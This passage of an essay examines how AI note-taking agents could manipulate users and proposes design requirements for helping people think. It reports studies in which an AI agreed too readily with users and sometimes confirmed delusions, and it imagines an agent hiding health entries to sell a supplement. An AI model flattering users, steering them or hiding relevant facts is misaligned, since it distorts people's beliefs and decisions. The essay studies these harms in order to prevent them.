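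Later writers have mostly tried to drop the intent requirement or loosen it. Noggle's entry describes several options. One is to say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense of the word, and another is to trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. Klenk's account offers a third, since an agent can be indifferent to reasons without having any feelings about them. On this account, whether the comment on Ana's entry is manipulative depends on why the AI produced it. It is manipulative if the AI did so because such comments bring people back, and the quality of her entry played no part.

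This seems the most useful approach for note agents, although it makes the answer depend on facts about training that users rarely have. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are still responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictable the systems become, so the approach doesn't excuse the company.

AI researchers have generally kept closer to the idea of hidden influence than philosophers have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts influence as manipulation only if it deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Few of the worries about note agents fit that definition if "deliberately" means with a conscious plan, but many could if it means what Ward's test measures.

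### What happens in real conversations

Companies train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, which creates an incentive to please users. The largest study of AI's influence on ordinary users, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), found that people often rate worrying conversations highly. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic.

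They were looking for what they call disempowerment, which is related to manipulation but defined by its results. An interaction disempowers someone if it leaves them with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or with actions that don't fit their values. In their example, which is close to Ana's situation, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly convince them that the land is only scrub or, without their noticing, pressure them into putting the economy before wildlife. It could also draft a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their views.

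Since a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one then rated the potential for each of the three kinds of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation counted as severe only if the AI did something like confirm a delusion, or the user systematically handed over moral judgement. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since rating a moderate case as mild would still count as agreement.

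Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Private notes, especially journals, have more in common with conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

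Most often, the AI agreed too readily with what users already believed, and they replied with more of the same. It seldom invented anything. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in this way in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could see the harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

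Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which people showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs that people had made judgements or taken actions that weren't their own, and those signs often included regret.

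This shows that a company can't rely on ratings to detect the problem. It doesn't prove that people prefer to be misled, because they chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less agreeable answer. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will like and that developers use in training. On prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from an AI, choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common.

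The study is less informative about the acts in Ana's notes. Her agent's praise would probably count as mild at most, and the published rates leave out mild cases. The tag and the link would not be counted if the agent added them in the background, because there would be no conversation to rate. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, but any effect of the agent's small choices on Ana would build up over months.

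### Is it enough to tell her, or to ask her?

Carroll and colleagues' distinction between persuasion and coercion is too simple. They suggest that someone who is aware of an influence is persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. On that view, telling Ana what the agent is doing and getting her agreement would rule out manipulation. But Zaire knows about the adverts and doesn't agree to them, and nobody is forcing her to do anything.

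Consent makes some one-sided help acceptable. If Ana asks for the strongest argument for closing the street, the agent does nothing wrong by giving her the story about the successful town and leaving out the other one. She knows the selection is one-sided and can ask for the opposite case. But if she ticked a box three months ago to allow "personalised suggestions", she doesn't know which links are one-sided, so she can't correct for them even though she consented.

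Disclosure could fail even when it is specific. Warning people about slanted autocomplete didn't reduce its effect on their views, so Ana might be just as affected if her agent labelled its link "one-sided". The label would still let her choose whether to read the story, and people are entitled to read things that may move them. But a company can't claim that the label protects her judgement unless it has checked. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measures how far people's beliefs shift when an interface reveals an AI's manipulative tactics during a conversation. That is a better measure than whether they noticed the label.

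Another possibility is to ask users. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking them in advance how they would like a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The advance question seems more reliable. Ana could tell her agent in the first week that she doesn't want it to take sides, and hold it to that. Her approval in the tenth week might itself be a result of the agent's influence, and the people in Sharma's study who had adopted false beliefs mostly still believed them.

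### What the law forbids

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of AI manipulation outright. According to *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act's banned practices, no assessment, documentation or consent makes these practices lawful, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that the ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only when several conditions are all met. The AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

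The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment withdrew nothing already in force. It added two prohibited practices, which have applied since 2 December 2026. On 4 February 2025, the European Commission adopted guidelines on the original prohibitions, which are not binding according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

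The word "purposefully" seems to require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the final text, linked the word to Carroll's notion of intent, under which a system can have a purpose without thinking as a person does. But the Act's final wording covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. A company therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying that its agent had learned to manipulate on its own.

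The Forum describes the ban's target as AI that subtly manipulates what people do without them noticing. This is close to Susser's account of manipulation as hidden influence, with an added requirement of harm. The phrase about informed decisions also somewhat resembles the older view that manipulation interferes with reason.

A note agent sold in the EU is an AI system, so the ban can apply to it, but it would almost certainly not cover any of the four acts in Ana's notes. If the one-sided link led her to support a weekend closure that she would otherwise have opposed, it would be hard to call the result significant harm. If it changed only her opinion, there might be no decision for the law to consider. The ban would matter more to someone whose notes are about her health. If an agent learned to hide her entries about side effects because doing so kept her buying an advertised supplement,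 and she became seriously ill, the case could well meet every condition of the ban.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies' own rules cover more. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, prohibited influencing people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It allowed appeals to emotion only where these are accurate and relevant. As a test, it said that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. These rules combine Susser's definition with the idea of bypassing reason. The constitution's section on honesty is closer to Noggle, because it rules out creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements.

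OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, said in its 2025 versions that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering included psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. A separate rule prohibited flattering users or simply agreeing with them. The rule about agendas doesn't exactly match any of the four definitions because it depends on whose purpose the steering serves, but the methods it lists bring it closest to Noggle's.

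Unlike the EU's ban, neither document requires significant harm, so both can apply to small acts in someone's notes. The one-sided link would break Anthropic's rule if the agent meant to give Ana a false impression, and OpenAI's if the agent had an agenda. Both companies discourage empty praise. The leading question is harder to classify, because people often ask such questions without trying to trick anyone.

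These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. Sharma's study found Claude confirming people's delusions, which no version of its constitution called for. The rules also apply only to the model, not to everything built around it. If the company that makes Ana's note application wrote its own program to decide which old entry she sees first, and tuned it to bring her back each morning, neither document would apply to that program.

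## How could an agent help someone think without manipulating them?

The EU's ban and the companies' rules mostly describe what an agent must not do. An agent could obey all of them and still lose Ana's question about the rain. The problems in her notes suggest seven requirements for a better agent. Each requirement states what would count as failing it, because any company can say it respects its users' thinking.

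| Requirement | The agent fails if |
|---|---|
| It serves the user's aims, not the provider's | it would show her something else if the provider gained nothing from her visits |
| The user writes first | it offers arguments or wording on a question before she has written about it, and she hasn't asked |
| Its questions open alternatives on more than one side | all its questions about an unsettled matter assume the same answer |
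| The user's words stay intact and separate | she can't get back what she wrote, or can't tell its text from hers |
| Every part carries provenance | she can't find out who or what wrote a sentence, when, and from which source |
| Changes are visible and reversible | it alters a page without telling her, or she can't undo the change |
| A proposal is not her view until she endorses it | it treats a sentence she hasn't accepted as her opinion |

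The list doesn't depend on any one definition of manipulation, but the evidence for it is uneven. Researchers have run fairly direct tests of letting her write first and asking her questions, while the evidence for keeping her words intact comes mainly from experiments on memory.

### Asking what the help is for

When Ana asks for a shorter version of an entry, she may want a reminder, a list of open questions or a paragraph for the council. Unless the agent knows which one she wants, it can't tell what is safe to leave out.

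The Microsoft paper *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, October 2026) tested software that prompts people to state their aims before it writes. In the study, 297 American workers each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a client company. For the first brief they wrote, about half used an ordinary chat window beside a document. The others used a "metacognitive scaffold", a set of on-screen planning controls that prompted them to specify the message, the reader, and what the reader should do, then offered ways to divide up the task. The AI wrote a draft only after these steps. Everyone wrote the second brief without the scaffold.

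The scaffold made the briefs slightly better. An AI judge, which saw only plain text, scored the first brief 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale and the second, written after the scaffold was removed, 0.07 points higher. Human raters, who scored about a fifth of the briefs, found a gap of more than 0.4 points on both, but they also saw the formatting, and people with the scaffold had used more headings. In the second task, people who had used the scaffold gave the AI clearer goals and broke the work into more steps. Even so, 119 of the 297 participants overall pasted much of the task's wording into a prompt, despite a £20 bonus for each of the best briefs.

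Three days later, the researchers asked people what they had written about. Among those who replied, 65% of the scaffold group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of those who had used the ordinary chat window. For the second brief, the figures were 54% and 38%. Naming the topic is a very easy test, yet more than half of the chat window group failed it on each brief. But only 159 people replied, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and no group worked without AI.

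The scaffold also had drawbacks. The first brief took 28 minutes with it and 16 without. Those who used it found the work more demanding, rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. The loss of control matters most for Ana. The scaffold generated many of the options that people chose from, so an agent that offered her a list of aims could shape the aims it was supposed to serve. An open question, such as "What do you want this for?", would leave more of the choice to her. Writing a brief for an imaginary client is also very different from writing a private note, and nobody in this experiment was trying to work out what they thought.

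Asking Ana about her aims doesn't stop the provider from pursuing its own. An auditor could check for this by comparing what the agent shows when its training rewards return visits with what it shows when its training doesn't. Ana can't run that comparison herself, but she could at least ask for a written rule about which old notes come up first, and for the right to change it. She could also ask where her notes go. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes a questionnaire about people's reliance on AI that runs entirely in the browser and transmits nothing. Alam offers no evidence that its scores are valid, but the design shows that software can help people examine their habits without giving a company a record of them.

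### Writing before the agent does

Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment on withholding AI at the start of a task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 Americans to imagine they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the water and offered to help deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying quality, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. They had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. Some could use a chatbot loaded with all the documents for the whole session, some only for the first third, some only for the last third, and the rest not at all.

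The researchers scored the essays mainly by counting valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how far to trust them.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With thirty minutes the order reversed, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that people who started alone gained far more from the extra time. With thirty minutes rather than ten, they produced about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who had the chatbot from the start produced hardly any more.

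Starting alone also seemed to help memory. Among people given thirty minutes, those without a chatbot could summarise about three of the seven documents afterwards, and those who had one throughout could summarise two. People with late access fell in between.

The most useful result for a note agent is that, among people given thirty minutes, those who got the chatbot late split their arguments more evenly between the two sides than those who never had it. Both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight of the people who got the chatbot late had argued only against the company's offer until then, and afterwards they added about two arguments each in favour of it. An even split isn't always better, since the evidence may favour one side. But Ana knows she wants the closure to work, so she has reason to ask for the other side once she has written her own.

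Kewenig and colleagues also cite Wong and Qiu, who had students think of ideas before consulting an LLM. These students did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without AI.

Ana has three months, so the thirty-minute result fits her case better than the ten-minute one. If a councillor rang and wanted her view by noon, the ten-minute result would apply, and she would be right to ask the agent for the main arguments at once. The requirement therefore only stops the agent from going first unless she asks it to.

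### Feedback on what people hand over

A designer could enforce write-first timing by locking the agent until Ana has typed something. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested a gentler approach in *Designing Against Deskilling* (September 2026). They had 704 people in Britain practise fractions and then answer six questions without help. During practice, most could consult an assistant, which explained the method by default and gave the full answer only on request. After each problem, some of them read feedback about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next time. For some, a correct answer earned ten points with no help or only guidance, five with an intermediate result, and one with the full answer.

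People who had only the assistant asked for the complete answer on 18% of problems, while those who also got feedback did so on 13%. They got 62% of the test questions right, compared with 67% for those with feedback. In the main analysis, which also included the groups with the points scheme, feedback cut the odds of asking for an answer by about half and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half. Both results passed the researchers' preregistered tests, but those tests looked only for an improvement, and the margins of error just reach the point of no effect. The points scheme made people consult the assistant less without improving their scores.

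The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. After asking for one complete answer, people asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. But people given feedback learned no more than they could have alone, since those who never had the assistant got 65% of the test right. The test also came right after the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

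For Ana, such feedback might read, "Your last five entries all began from one of my questions." She could then decide whether that bothered her. Unlike fraction problems, opinions about a street have no correct answers, so the agent could report which parts of her thinking she had handed over to it, but not what she had lost as a result.

### Questions on more than one side

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) is an influential earlier test of the idea that AI should ask instead of tell. In it, 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got explanations from a system that was always right, and some got the same kind of information as a question. Those who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups, which is surprising because those who got explanations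 only had to believe them.

Later work is more mixed. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, a study of 628 people, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that explanations can also build skill if they address the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably have made. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues on more open-ended design work, in which people whose AI asked questions reflected more on the underlying problem than people without AI. Microsoft's design guidance, *AI-framed questioning*, recommends Danry's method but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

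Experts may find such questions tedious. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (2026), Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues showed six spine specialists a program that added questions to its predictions about treatments for back pain. The specialists expected little benefit for themselves because they already considered most of what the questions covered, but they thought the questions could serve as reminders at the end of a long day or help novices. They said a useful question has to fit the case, raise something outside routine reasoning, have an answer the person can act on, come at a good moment and not demand too much.

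When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write the questions, a few mentioned facts that weren't in the patients' data, such as haemoglobin levels. A similar error could do harm in Ana's notes. If her agent asked "Why did the café lose trade too?", she might later remember the false claim in the question as her own observation. The agent's questions therefore need sources as much as its statements do.

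The statements in Danry's experiment were either valid or not, so it doesn't show that questions help people weigh a father's walk against a crowded market. It also didn't test whether asking questions on both sides prevents steering. The reason for that part of the requirement is the risk that one-sided questions will fill Ana's notes with one-sided answers. The requirement should apply only to what is unsettled, because pretending there are two sides to a traffic count would also mislead her.

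### Recording where words and ideas came from

Alam cites a finding by Peters and Chin-Yee that language models systematically drop qualifiers when they summarise research, which makes the results look more general than they are. Ana's agent likewise dropped the doubt from "Closure, or the rain??". If the original entry stays intact beside the summary, she can recover that doubt. One of Kewenig's participants similarly wanted to "lock" sentences so that the AI couldn't change them.

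*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, an editor that records what an AI contributes to a text. Passages pasted from GPT-4 appear in orange, and writers can mark a passage green if the AI influenced it without supplying the words. A timeline links each prompt to the text it led to, and a chart shows the AI's share. Thirteen published writers each spent 20 minutes on a story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in a plain editor. They prompted the AI about as often in both, but its text made up an average of 3.5% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7% of the others. They also felt more comfortable about publishing the HaLLMark story under their own names, with an average rating of 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.4 for the other story. With so few writers, these averages are uncertain.

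Some of the drop in AI text may be cosmetic, because HaLLMark removes its orange mark as soon as a writer rewords a passage, even if the idea is still the AI's. One participant said that the display "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". Zindulka's participants were worst at naming the source of an idea when the AI had supplied it and they had written it up themselves, so HaLLMark removes its automatic mark where people most need it. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect the AI's influence automatically, but found the methods too unreliable to use.

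A note agent could avoid this problem by recording who supplied an idea separately from who worded it. Ana's paragraph about weekends would then carry the label "wording: Ana; idea: agent's question, week six" however often she rewrote it. Such records may correct people's estimates of their own contribution. Kewenig and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found AI made 11 to 26% of the contributions that shaped people's goals in real conversations, and that people changed their estimates of their own share when they saw a record.

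Recording who wrote each part of a text doesn't make the text fair. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) points out that HaLLMark shows which text came from the AI but not why, and has no way to detect bias. Ana would see that the agent had added the story about the successful town, but not that it had left out the other one. The record should therefore also list what the agent found but didn't use.

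All these labels could clutter a diary. Two of Hoque's thirteen writers wanted an option to switch off the colours, which they thought could distract writers in the long run. Some also thought the display might make writers nervous about overusing the AI. A reasonable compromise is to record everything but show little of it. If the agent's text always sits in a separate panel, Ana can see which text is hers without colours, and can open the details when she is about to rely on a sentence.

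The agent should show the same restraint in reporting changes, because she would learn to ignore alerts if she got one for each of 45 revised pages. It could alert her only when a revision removes a doubt, closes an open question or gives her an opinion. The agent might miss such a revision, but a much simpler program could compare the two versions and flag every lost question mark, "maybe" and "not sure". An undo button is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it restores the page without reversing the edit's effect on the reader's views. People whose views had shifted after using slanted autocomplete kept their new views even when they learned about the slant.

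### What counts as her view

"Ana supports the closure" stayed in Ana's notes for weeks because the agent had only one way to store a sentence about her. It needs at least four labels for such sentences: proposed, exploring, accepted and rejected. "Exploring" matters because someone can work on an idea for two weeks without believing it. That difference led Çögenli to call for records of endorsement in research with AI. With these labels, the agent may describe something as Ana's opinion only if she wrote it as her opinion or accepted it, and it must include the date because she may change her mind.

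Pressing "accept" can become a habit, as pressing tab did for one of Bhat's essay writers. The agent can reduce this problem by asking for approval less often. Most of its summaries can remain proposals indefinitely. It could ask only about sentences that state her opinion or settle something she had left open, one at a time, with no button to accept them all. If she didn't respond, the sentence would remain a proposal. Even then, she might click without thinking, so the agent should give an accepted sentence less weight than one she wrote herself.

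### Effort, paternalism and disability

People often prefer the help that takes the least effort, as Chen's students did with finished notes, so a company that makes its agent more demanding may lose users to a competitor. But that preference doesn't show that the demanding agent is worse. Kewenig's participants rated the scaffold as less helpful, yet they wrote slightly better briefs with it.

But effort has no value in itself. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment by Lira and colleagues in which people who practised writing cover letters with AI-written examples put in less effort and later wrote better letters without help. A good agent would save Ana whatever effort it can without taking over her judgement, for example by finding the bus timetable, adding up the traffic counts and fixing her spelling.

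A harder objection is that Ana, as an adult, is entitled to decide how hard to think, and that software treats her like a child if it makes her work for her own good. Most of the requirements avoid this objection because they restrict only the agent. Ana does no extra work when it leaves her words alone or ignores its provider's interest in her visits. The objection applies to writing first and to endorsement, which do require effort from her. Maier's feedback suggests a way to meet it, since people could still get every answer by asking and could decide how much help to request. Maier and colleagues also note that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people get around the restrictions.

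Ana should therefore be able to switch off write-first timing for one question, for a day or permanently. The default still steers her, as any default would, but she can see it and change it. If she asks for the arguments on both sides, it would be paternalistic for the agent to refuse because she hadn't yet tried to list them herself.

Writing first is an obstacle for some people. Someone with a tremor may be unable to type, and someone with dyslexia may lose a thought while struggling to spell it. The person's own thinking should still come first, but it can be speech, a drawing or a few words for the agent to expand. The agent then keeps the recording or drawing intact as the original. Orange and green marks would also not work for many colour-blind readers or anyone who uses a screen reader, so the notes need text labels showing who wrote what.

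People who need more help don't necessarily need an agent to write finished notes for them. Chen's students all found note-taking hard, and they did best with short summaries. But a person with severe memory loss may need an agent that writes nearly everything, and may be unable to judge its proposals weeks later. The best time to ask them "Is this right?" is when the agent writes the note, and a record of their answer matters more than it does for Ana.

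### The Saturday note again

Suppose Ana has an agent built to these requirements. She comes home from the market and types the same 53 words as before, from "Street shut for the market till 2" to "Not sure wanting it is a reason". The agent doesn't suggest any words while she types. When she closes the entry, it saves the text so that only she can edit it.

She asks for a shorter version, and the agent asks what she wants it for. She answers that she wants to find the loose ends later. In a separate panel, it writes:

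> Did the bakery sell less because of the closure or the rain?
> How would Dad get from the car park?
> Is wanting the closure to work a reason for it?

This version is three words shorter than the first summary she got, and it still includes the rain and her warning to herself. It leaves out the crowds, which is safe because she has said what the list is for. Each line is marked as a proposal and links to the words it came from.

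The second line is wrong, though. Ana opens the link and sees that she had only stated that her father couldn't have done the walk. The agent had turned her statement into a problem for someone to solve. She rejects the line and types, "Should it close at all if Dad can't come?" The agent records the question as hers and keeps the rejected line in the log.

It then offers two questions together: "Who couldn't come because the street was shut?" and "Who came only because it was?" She marks both as "exploring". The agent has still decided what she will think about on Sunday, and no requirement on the list prevents that. But the questions could lead her to different conclusions, and the log will record where they came from.

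In the fifth week Ana adds the traffic survey. The agent drafts a new sentence for its page on trade, blaming the bakery's bad Saturday on the loss of drivers. The crude program detects that the change would remove a question mark, so Ana sees the old and new versions side by side with the message "This would close a question you left open." She looks at the survey, which counted cars rather than customers, and rejects the change.

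Before the council meeting, she selects the line about the bakery for her speech. The record beside it reads "Source: Rosa, in conversation. Cause: not known." She can tell the council this, or wait for a dry market day and ask Rosa again.
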